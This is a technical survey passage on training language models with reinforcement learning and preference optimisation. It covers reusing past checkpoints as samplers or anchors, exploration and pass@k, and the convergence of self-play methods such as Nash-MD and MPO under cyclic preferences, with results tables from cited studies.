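### Reusing responses from earlier stages

Poor coverage in a sampler causes missing data rather than a high penalty. The stored responses may not include ones that the current model would often write, in which case the model learns nothing about them from training. The inequality behind the KL bound also applies here, and *DoubleFree* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to justify training on old responses.

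In the DoubleFree experiments, researchers used reinforcement learning to train three copies of one model separately, one each on mathematics, code and instruction following. They then distilled these specialists into a fresh copy of the original model. In the standard method, this student writes new responses throughout training, and the specialists stay loaded to score them. DoubleFree instead uses responses from the specialists' own training runs. For each subject, the responses come from an arithmetic mixture of the specialist's past checkpoints, so the sampler is a true mixture of past versions, but of the specialist rather than the student. The final specialists act as teachers and score every stored token once, before the student's training starts.

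Wang and colleagues prove that the average update from stored responses differs from the average update from fresh ones by at most a constant times δ. Here δ² is the chi-squared divergence of the student from the stored mixture, a measure that becomes large when the student often writes responses that are rare in the store. For each past checkpoint π_i with weight w_i,

1 + δ² ≤ (1 + χ²(π ‖ π_i)) / w_i

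The mixture covers the student well if any one checkpoint with a reasonable weight does. Checkpoints can also cover responses that others miss. For example, a response that is rare at the start and end of training may have been common in the middle.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, which averaged 45.6% before any of this training. Accuracy is the average over the three subjects, and the GPU-hours cover only the distillation stage.

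| Source of the student's training responses | Accuracy (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Current student (standard method) | 57.99 | 92.3 |
| Original model | 58.13 | 19.9 |
| Final specialists | 57.78 | 42.1 |
| Specialists' past checkpoints (DoubleFree) | 58.18 | 17.6 |

DoubleFree cut compute by four fifths and kept the accuracy, though on two other models it ended about half a point below the standard method. There is much weaker evidence that a mixture of checkpoints is a better source of responses than a single checkpoint. Responses from the original model did equally well with slightly more compute, and DoubleFree's score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three runs. That score also depends on a filter, which picked one response at random from the four with the highest rewards out of eight. Picking from all eight gave 57.63%.

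The mixture did better on measures of coverage. The original model covered the student's responses badly once the student had improved, and the final specialists covered them badly at the beginning. The mixture avoided both problems, although the final specialists sometimes did better than the mixture. The student also trained on the stored responses in the order the specialists had written them, so each batch came from a narrow part of the history and the full mixture was covered only over the whole run.

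### What a mixture of past versions cannot find

A store of old responses contains only what past versions wrote. More generally, an arithmetic mixture never gives a response more probability than its highest probability under any member. A geometric mixture can exceed that maximum when all its members give the response moderate probability, but a response with zero probability in every member still has zero probability in the mixture. Past versions can help a model retain existing skills, but exploration has to come from another source.

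This problem does not appear in the formula for c_t because the formula assumes that the reward of every possible response is known. Suppose the best solution to a task has a probability of one in a billion. With the latest iterate as the anchor and a reward advantage of β, exact optimisation would make it the most likely response within 21 rounds. Real training learns from the responses it samples, and would almost certainly never sample this one. Drawing from earlier iterates would not help if the solution was at least as rare there.

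*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes separating three goals that a single reward for correct answers combines: keeping rare useful solutions, making reliable ones more reliable, and discovering new ones. Mixing in past versions of the model can plausibly help with the first goal.

Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning does the third at all. They usually measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) treats pass@k as an observable proxy for coverage, because a model that gives a complete solution a reasonable probability will find it after enough attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that base models catch up with their trained versions when k is large, and took this as evidence that training mainly helps a model find solutions it could already reach.

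Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, saw the same pattern on 120 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. They also tested two ways to combine the trained model with a single earlier checkpoint, the base model, when generating answers. One was an arithmetic mixture of whole responses, with 92% from the trained model and 8% from the base. The other generated text with the base model but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions.

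| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26 | 61.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.77 | 61.40 |
| Mixture of whole responses | 19.00 | 61.45 |
| Token replacement | 18.98 | 67.50 |

The whole-response mixture gained almost nothing at 256 attempts. With a weight of 0.08, the base model writes only about 20 of the 256 responses, and a solution that only the base model finds takes 12.5 times as many attempts. This is consistent with the coverage bound, because log(1/0.08) is about 2.5 and a penalty of 2.5β is small when the mixture is used as an anchor. A developer who wants old skills to show up in the training data therefore has to give old checkpoints substantial weight, even though a small weight is enough in an anchor.

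Token replacement did better because both models contributed to every response. It beat the trained model by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Token replacement also has to run both models at every step. Zhang and colleagues note that their result doesn't show that training created solutions the base model lacked.

Work from the past year has added evidence on both sides:

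- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), from November, concludes that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping how it represents errors in arithmetic reasoning internally.
- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were indistinguishable from zero in early checkpoints and clearly positive by the end of training.
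- *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build new abilities out of sub-tasks it can already solve. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half of the time, it succeeds once in about a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time.

The last argument makes the dispute partly a matter of definition, because sharper steps together lead to a solution that the base model would almost never have produced.

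The most informative experiment is in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems with no KL penalty. Early in training, the model became able to solve some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model could solve, so the total fell. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

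Judged by pass@k, much of the training was wasted. A problem with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k, so if the model solves it once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost 1, and further updates can only narrow the set of solutions. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another model only on problems that the current model had failed in all eight attempts. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks.

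Surprisingly, a model can learn from failed attempts alone. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct sample offers no successful reasoning to reinforce, and standard GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. The experiment instead used a reward of −1 for each wrong answer. The updates made the sampled mistakes less likely, which left more probability for all other responses.

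Reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a given number of attempts, but ordinary training often loses more solvable problems than it gains. The losses are a form of forgetting. The checkpoint from the fifth pass still solved problems that the final one had lost, with nearly the same pass@1, so it is an obvious candidate for a sampler or an anchor in the later passes. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but stopping one of their comparison methods after five passes instead of twenty raised pass@256 from 77.9% to 79.4% on one benchmark and lowered pass@1 somewhat. All of these experiments used models of at most about 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about what much larger models can discover.

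### Moving the reference forward

Each time a developer replaces a fixed anchor, c can grow again instead of stopping at 1. NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL, relies on such resets.

*Scaling Up RL* describes a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, divided into eight stages. The researchers reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. For example, the score on programming problems dropped sharply at the end of the first stage. It recovered after a reset, and training continued to make progress. Over the whole run, average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

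The report doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. Every reset also cleared the optimiser state, and several coincided with new data, a changed reward or more samples per prompt. The KL weight was only 0.0001. The gains are also weak evidence of new abilities, because the scores average single attempts rather than measuring pass@k at large k. Part of the improvement on logic puzzles came from formatting, since the original model put its answers in a box when the instructions asked for tags. On harder kinds of puzzle the trained model often made no real progress, which the researchers attributed to missing skills or background knowledge.

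### Reshaping the reference with rewards

In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) reshape a single reference instead of mixing past versions. Their method, RAPO, raises the reference probability of each response to a power φ(r) that lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the reward, then renormalises. High-reward responses keep a probability close to the original, while the distribution over low-reward responses becomes flatter, so the reference no longer pulls the policy toward familiar failures.

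RAPO also reverses the KL penalty, from KL(π ‖ π_ref) to KL(π_ref ‖ π), and adds a bonus for randomness. With the usual direction, the best policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference never gives, even with the bonus. The reversal allows such responses a positive probability, proportional to the exponential of their reward divided by the bonus weight. The practical version estimates the reversed penalty from the new policy's own samples. A sampled token that the reference would practically never choose then adds about 1 to the estimate, whereas the −log π_ref term in the usual penalty has no upper limit. But these samples rarely include old behaviour that the policy has already dropped, so the estimate can easily fail to detect that it is gone.

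The table shows pass@1024 in percent on two years of AIME problems. The row without reweighting keeps the reversed penalty.

| Training | 3B, 2024 | 3B, 2025 | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 60.0 | 77.7 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, usual penalty | 65.6 | 64.6 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| RAPO without reweighting | 66.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| RAPO | 63.0 | 65.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |

Reweighting helped in one of the four columns and hurt in the other three. It looks better on the problems that the 7B base model failed in all 2,048 attempts. On those problems, RAPO's pass@1024 was 35.0% with reweighting and 20.0% without it for 2024, and 47.9% with it and 22.0% without it for 2025. But the base model's scores imply that this group contains at most six of the 2024 problems and ten of the 2025 problems. For the 3B model, reweighting gave no gain on such problems. The evidence for the reversed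 penalty is somewhat stronger, though it comes from only about 30 problems a year.

Reversed penalties toward several old policies combine into a single penalty toward their arithmetic mixture, so RAPO's penalty could also work with past iterates, though Deng and colleagues did not test this. It would protect old skills and still allow responses that the old policies do not produce, at least if the penalty were estimated using samples from those policies.

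ExpRL brings in information from outside the model. On problems that the base model failed in all 64 attempts, a judge compares each attempt with a human-written solution, which the model never sees, and rewards partial progress. Xiang and colleagues report that this prepared a model for later reinforcement learning better than imitating the solutions or rewarding only final answers.

### A bonus for exploring

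The approaches above still leave the choice of what to try mostly to chance. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail badly. They study online DPO, in which the current policy writes both responses of every pair, and construct a case with only two possible responses, where the base policy almost never gives the better one. For small β, there is a constant probability that every policy in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds stays clearly worse than the optimum. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds of one comparison each.

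Their algorithm, XPO, changes two things. In each round, it does the following:

1. The current policy writes one response and the base policy writes the other.
2. A judge picks the better one, and the pair joins all the earlier pairs.
3. Training minimises the DPO loss on the whole collection, anchored to the base policy, plus a bonus term: a small weight times the sum of log π(ỹ) over all the base policy's responses ỹ.

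Minimising that last term makes typical base responses less likely and unfamiliar ones more likely. Suppose the base policy gives a familiar response F 99.9% of the time and a new response N 0.1% of the time. Nearly every early pair contains F twice, so ordinary DPO learns nothing from it. The bonus lowers the probability of F until the policy starts to produce N. The DPO loss then makes N less likely again if it loses its comparisons with F, while the policy keeps N if it wins them.

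Having an old version, such as the base policy, write one response in each pair can also help the model explore. When β is small, a single unlucky comparison can move nearly all the probability to the worse response. If the current policy then writes both responses, every pair contains the same response twice and nothing corrects the error. Xie and colleagues report that sampling both from the current policy can stop exploration even when the base policy has good coverage. If an old version writes one of them, the two responses can still differ, so later comparisons can correct the error.

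The number of comparisons XPO needs for an error of ε grows roughly as C · log|Π| / ε², where |Π| is the number of policies it can choose from. C is the smallest number for which some distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any of those policies gives it. In the two-response case, C is at most 2 and the factor exp(1/β) disappears. For long responses, C could be very large. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a loss that is hard to minimise when β is small.

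Xie and colleagues ran three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and compared the result with the same procedure without the bonus.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Three rounds without the bonus | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| Three rounds with the bonus | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |

The model trained with the bonus scored higher on both chat benchmarks and on school arithmetic, so exploring did not visibly weaken its existing skills. But the researchers warn that win rates can differ by 3 or 4 points between runs with different random seeds, which is more than the gains on the chat benchmarks.

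The guarantee also covers a version in which the second response comes from a uniform arithmetic mixture of all past iterates. The bonus would then lower the probability of responses the model has often written before. If the same mixture were used as an anchor, it would instead keep the policy near its old responses. This version remains untested because the experiments used only the base policy for the second response.

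## Does repeated training against past iterates settle down?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a reward that gives every response a single score. Human preferences can't always be represented this way, because they can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* shows how a cycle can arise even if no individual has circular preferences. Suppose three equally large groups judge the responses A, B and C. One group always prefers A to B, another B to C, and the third C to A. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Across the whole population, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

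No response in this cycle is best, so a more sensible target is a Nash equilibrium, which in this setting is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. For this cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. The examples below use a stronger cycle, in which each response beats the next 80% of the time.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In every round, each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. If a language model plays against its own history, π_(t+1) is the policy π that maximises

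P(π ≻ π̄_t), where π̄_t = (π_1 + … + π_t)/t

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. Training samples the opponent's responses from π̄_t, a uniform arithmetic mixture of all past iterates, and uses no anchor.

Suppose π_1 always answers A, and the model keeps its current answer when two are tied. It answers C for the next three rounds, because C beats A. By then C makes up enough of the history that B does better, so the model answers B for six rounds and then A for nine.

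| Round | Average play (A, B, C) | Latest policy | Best opponent's win rate against the average | Best opponent's win rate against the latest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10%, 60%, 30% | Always B | 59% | 80% |
| 46 | 22%, 46%, 33% | Always B | 54% | 80% |
| 976 | 33%, 31%, 36% | Always C | 51% | 80% |

Each run of identical answers is three rounds longer than the one before. The history grows faster than the runs, so each run shifts the average less, and the average approaches the equilibrium. The latest policy never approaches it, because the best response to a nearly even mixture is still a single answer.

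Gentler updates can also fail to settle down. In mirror descent, the latest iterate is both the sampler and the anchor, and each round multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)), where the step size η is the inverse of the round's KL weight β. The average of the iterates converges to the equilibrium, but the iterates themselves can keep circling it. Researchers therefore distinguish average-iterate convergence from last-iterate convergence.

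The distinction affects which model a developer should deploy. A guarantee for the average covers a system that stores every iterate and picks one at random for each prompt. It does not cover the latest checkpoint, which in the example loses 80% of its comparisons against some opponent. Alami and colleagues scored the latest iterate when they tested their full-history sampler, so they could not rely on this guarantee. Averaging the checkpoints' weights takes fewer resources than storing every iterate, but a policy that keeps circling may not stay close enough to its earlier versions for this to work.

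### Nash-MD

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* introduces Nash-MD, whose latest policy converges without any stored history. It changes the game by penalising both players for leaving the base policy, with a permanent weight τ:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_0) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_0)

This regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. A round of Nash-MD has two steps:

1. Form the geometric mixture m_t ∝ π_t^α · π_0^(1−α), where α = 1 − ητ.
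2. Set π_(t+1) ∝ m_t · exp(η · P(y ≻ m_t)).

The mixture m_t is the anchor, and the opposing responses are also sampled from it. Mirror descent on the same regularised game would use the same anchor but sample the opposing responses from π_t.

If the step size shrinks as η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance from the regularised equilibrium π*_τ satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

For τ = 0.1, the bound falls below 0.1 only after about 8,000 rounds. With a constant step size, it levels off at 2η/τ instead of reaching zero. The theorem also assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities, which neural network training only approximates.

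The regularised equilibrium can be far from the original one. Suppose a response W beats its only alternative 80% of the time, but the base policy gives W a probability of 10%. At the original equilibrium, the policy always answers W. At the regularised equilibrium, the probability of W is 69% when τ = 0.1 and 23% when τ = 0.3.

The paper tests a neural version on text summarisation, with α held constant. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes α as ranging from pure self-play to a fixed opponent. A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the resulting summaries. The table shows how often it preferred each model's summaries to those of the model trained by pure self-play.

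| Opponent during training | Win rate against self-play (%) |
|---|---|
| Current policy, α = 1 (self-play) | 50.0 |
| Blend, α = 0.875 | 59.2 |
| Blend, α = 0.75 | 50.4 |
| Blend, α = 0.625 | 54.5 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 49.9 |
| Blend, α = 0.25 | 31.0 |
| Base policy, α = 0 | 21.1 |
| EMA of past weights, ρ = 0.999 | 44.5 |
| EMA of past weights, ρ = 0.9995 | 36.2 |

A small share of the base policy seems to help, although the dip at α = 0.75 suggests that differences of several points may be noise. The EMA opponents most resemble fictitious play, and both did worse than self-play. These rows show scores for the latest policy, however. With ρ = 0.9995, the averaged model beat its own latest version in 65.9% of comparisons, as one would expect if averages converge better than last iterates, but with ρ = 0.999 it won only 48.0%. All these methods used the same training parameters without tuning,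 so an EMA opponent might do better with tuning.

### Refreshing the anchor

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) aims for the equilibrium of the original game. MPO penalises each update for moving away from two policies: the latest iterate, with weight 1/η, and a slower-changing reference called the magnet, with weight τ. By the sum-of-KLs identity, the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty for moving away from a geometric mixture of the two policies, with weight α = 1/(1 + ητ) on the latest iterate.

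While the magnet stays fixed, the policy approaches the equilibrium of a regularised game. If the steps are small enough, each step multiplies the policy's distance from that equilibrium by at most 1/(1 + ητ). With η = τ = 0.1, about 460 steps reduce the distance a hundredfold. The magnet then moves to the equilibrium just reached, which starts a new regularised game.

In the example with response W and τ = 0.1, W has a probability of 69%, 98% and 99.9% in the successive equilibria. Wang and colleagues prove that every refresh brings the policy closer to an equilibrium of the original game, and that the sequence converges to one. The fast rate applies only within each regularised game, since the theorem about refreshing gives no rate. The magnet is always a single earlier checkpoint, so MPO needs less storage than a mixture would.

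### Newer guarantees

More recently, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that optimistic multiplicative weights reaches the original equilibrium without a permanent penalty. Each round first makes a trial update against the previous trial policy, then repeats the update from the same starting point against the new trial policy. This anticipates the opponent's next move, which damps the circling. After an initial period, the number of rounds needed to come within δ of the equilibrium grows only with log(1/δ). Mirror descent needs about 1/δ² rounds, and even then only the average of its policies is that close.

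The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability. A cycle of three good responses meets this condition, but a language model can also write nonsense that loses to all of them, and no equilibrium would give it any probability. The bound on the initial period also grows with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. The paper also cites a result that last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of methods, including this one, even with two actions per player.

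These guarantees assume that the algorithm has access to the exact win probabilities. In practice, it has only the outcomes of comparisons. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that the error of the average iterate can then shrink as t^(−1/2) after t rounds, while the error of the last iterate shrinks at best as t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the first rate, a million at the second and 100 million at the third.

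The same paper shows that the last iterate can match the average's rate if the algorithm also observes the opponent's actions. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) improves the rate's dependence on the number of actions to the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, and points out that preference learning satisfies the condition because both responses in a comparison are visible. In principle, a developer doesn't have to deploy a mixture to get the best rate. But these results are for games with d actions, and a language model has an astronomically large number of possible responses.

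### Blending both the sampler and the anchor

Chen and colleagues, a different group, analyse a loop much closer to iterative alignment in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They use identity preference optimisation and blend the latest iterate with a fixed distribution in both roles:

- **Anchor:** a geometric mixture, π_t^α · π_0^(1−α), renormalised.
- **Sampler:** an arithmetic mixture, μ_t = λ · π_t + (1 − λ) · ν, where ν is a fixed source of responses such as an early checkpoint.

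Exact training then gives

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_0(y)^(1−α) · exp(η · P(y ≻ μ_t))

Consider a three-response cycle in which each response beats the next with probability ½ + a, and let π_0 and ν be uniform. The uniform policy then reproduces itself. If a policy deviates slightly from uniform, the anchor keeps a fraction α of the deviation. The preferences add a push at right angles to it, with a relative size of aηλ/√3. By Pythagoras, the deviation grows if

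α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1

and the policy then keeps oscillating around the uniform point instead of converging to it. A second theorem guarantees convergence from any starting point, for any preferences, if

α + (ηλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

Here P is the table of win probabilities, and the norm measures how strongly the preferences can drive a cycle. For the three-response cycle, the norm equals √3 · a.

With a = 0.3, λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the second condition guarantees convergence for η below about 1.9 (β above 0.52), and the first gives oscillation for η above 5 (β below 0.2). Neither condition determines what happens between these values. The calculation behind the first condition shows that small deviations from the uniform policy die out in this range, shrinking by 28% per round at η = 3, but it doesn't rule out a persistent cycle farther from that policy.

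DPO starts to oscillate at a lower η because the second term in its oscillation condition is 16 times as large, which lowers the threshold in this example from η = 5 to η = 1.25. A typical β of 0.1 corresponds to η = 10, far above that threshold. Real DPO rounds are probably more stable than this calculation suggests, because they stop well short of the exact optimum.

With α = 1, the oscillation condition holds for every positive η and λ, so on this cycle a loop that always anchors to the latest iterate never settles. MPO also keeps replacing its anchor (the magnet), but it converges because it waits longer between replacements. With a = 0.3, λ = 1 and η = 5, replacing the anchor after every update makes a small deviation grow by 32% per round. Replacing it only after the policy has reached the equilibrium of a regularised game with τ = 1/η = 0.2 makes the deviation shrink by 24% per replacement.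 Each policy is then a best response to itself under the penalty, rather than to its predecessor.

Chen and colleagues analyse a system in which the next policy depends only on the latest one and two fixed distributions, so their theorems don't cover a sampler or an anchor that averages all past iterates.

A rough calculation for small deviations suggests how such a mixture would behave on the cycle. Let the sampler be a uniform arithmetic mixture of π_0 to π_t, and the anchor a uniform geometric one. Each round then multiplies the size of the average deviation by

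√(1 + a²η² / (3(t + 2)²))

The sideways push fades as the history grows. With a = 0.3 and η = 5, the average deviation never shrinks, but it grows by only about 26% however long training continues. The average also turns increasingly slowly: a full circle beginning in round 10 would end around round 14,000. Over any realistic number of rounds, the policy would look stable without having reached the equilibrium, because it would barely move.

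### When one response is best

If preferences have a clear order, the same loop has the opposite problem and concentrates on one response. Chen and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences, meaning that if response A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. They also assume that each response does strictly better than the next-ranked one against at least one opponent.

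With α = 1, the probability of the top response approaches 1. For α and λ below 1, it eventually stays above

1 − 1 / (exp(ηλδ / (2(1 − α))) − 1)

where δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest gap between neighbouring responses' win rates against ν. A model with two responses shows how this works. If the better one wins 80% of the time, its log-odds settle at their value under π_0 plus 0.3η/(1 − α), which reflects the 1/(1 − α) limit of a blended anchor. The table shows its final probability for η = 5.

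| Weight α on the latest iterate | π_0 gives it 50% | π_0 gives it 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 17% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The theorem's bound is much looser than these values. With equal starting probabilities and λ = 0.5, it guarantees only 82% when α = 0.9 and nothing when α = 0.5. It also guarantees nothing when λ = 1, because δ is then zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is largely insensitive to the choice of π_0 and ν, but the last column of the table suggests that π_0 can matter. Their proof bounds how far the log-odds rise above their value under π_0, so the stated result requires a base policy that doesn't rank the responses in the wrong order. With a moderate α, a base policy that strongly disfavours the best response can keep it rare indefinitely.

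### Simulations with human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested the formulas on HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. Of the resulting tables of win probabilities, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 were cyclic. They left out the rest.

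Only 1.6% of the prompts gave a cycle, and those cycles came from judging different pairs by different criteria. Real annotators may also switch criteria, but the simulation doesn't measure how often they do.

The researchers did not train a language model, but applied the update 3,000 times to a uniform starting policy for each table of four responses. On the cyclic tables, the oscillations were larger on average when α or ηλ was higher, though their size varied a lot between tables. On the transitive tables, a larger α or η moved the final policy closer to a single response. Raising λ alone made the final policy slightly more varied, which conflicts with the paper's general warning that more on-policy sampling increases concentration.

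The DPO version behaved similarly, except that α had little effect on the oscillations, which depended mostly on η and λ. For DPO, the simulations therefore support taking smaller steps or mixing old responses into the sampler more than they support blending the anchor. The researchers also replaced the exact win probabilities in two example tables with estimates from five simulated comparisons per pair. The same patterns appeared, but individual runs with strong updates varied widely.

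### Concentration or lost diversity

Whether concentration is a problem depends on the task. When a question has one correct answer, a developer wants the model to give that answer nearly every time, though not necessarily by the same method. When a user asks for a story or advice, always giving the most popular response discards others that many people would prefer. This narrowing differs from model collapse caused by synthetic data because it results from the preferences and occurs even when training has no sampling error.

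In the three-group example, suppose one group has 32% of the people and the other two have 34% each. Maximising a single reward score would always choose the same response, while the Nash equilibrium would choose the three responses with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* presents this as better alignment with diverse preferences. But the equilibrium preserves diversity only because these preferences form a cycle. If one response beat every other by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium would always choose it, even though 49% of people would prefer the alternative in each comparison.

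The sampler can also change which response wins. Suppose A beats both B and C 58% of the time, and B beats C 92% of the time. These preferences are transitive but not strongly transitive. If the sampler gives A and B equally often, A has the higher average win rate, 54% against 46%. If it gives all three equally often, B leads by 61% to 55%, because B beats C far more often than A does. Adding an old iterate that often writes C could therefore shift training toward B, even though people prefer A to B. Chen and colleagues prove that for every fixed sampler, some set of preferences leads to this kind of mistake.

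When several responses are equally good, many policies are equilibria, and the reference can determine which one training reaches. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) proposes shaping the reference to choose one. If optimistic multiplicative weights converges, it reaches the equilibrium closest to its starting policy in KL divergence. A model that starts with a 90:10 split between two equally good responses therefore keeps that split. If older iterates used both responses more evenly, an anchor that included them would pull the split back toward balance, even though neither response is preferred.
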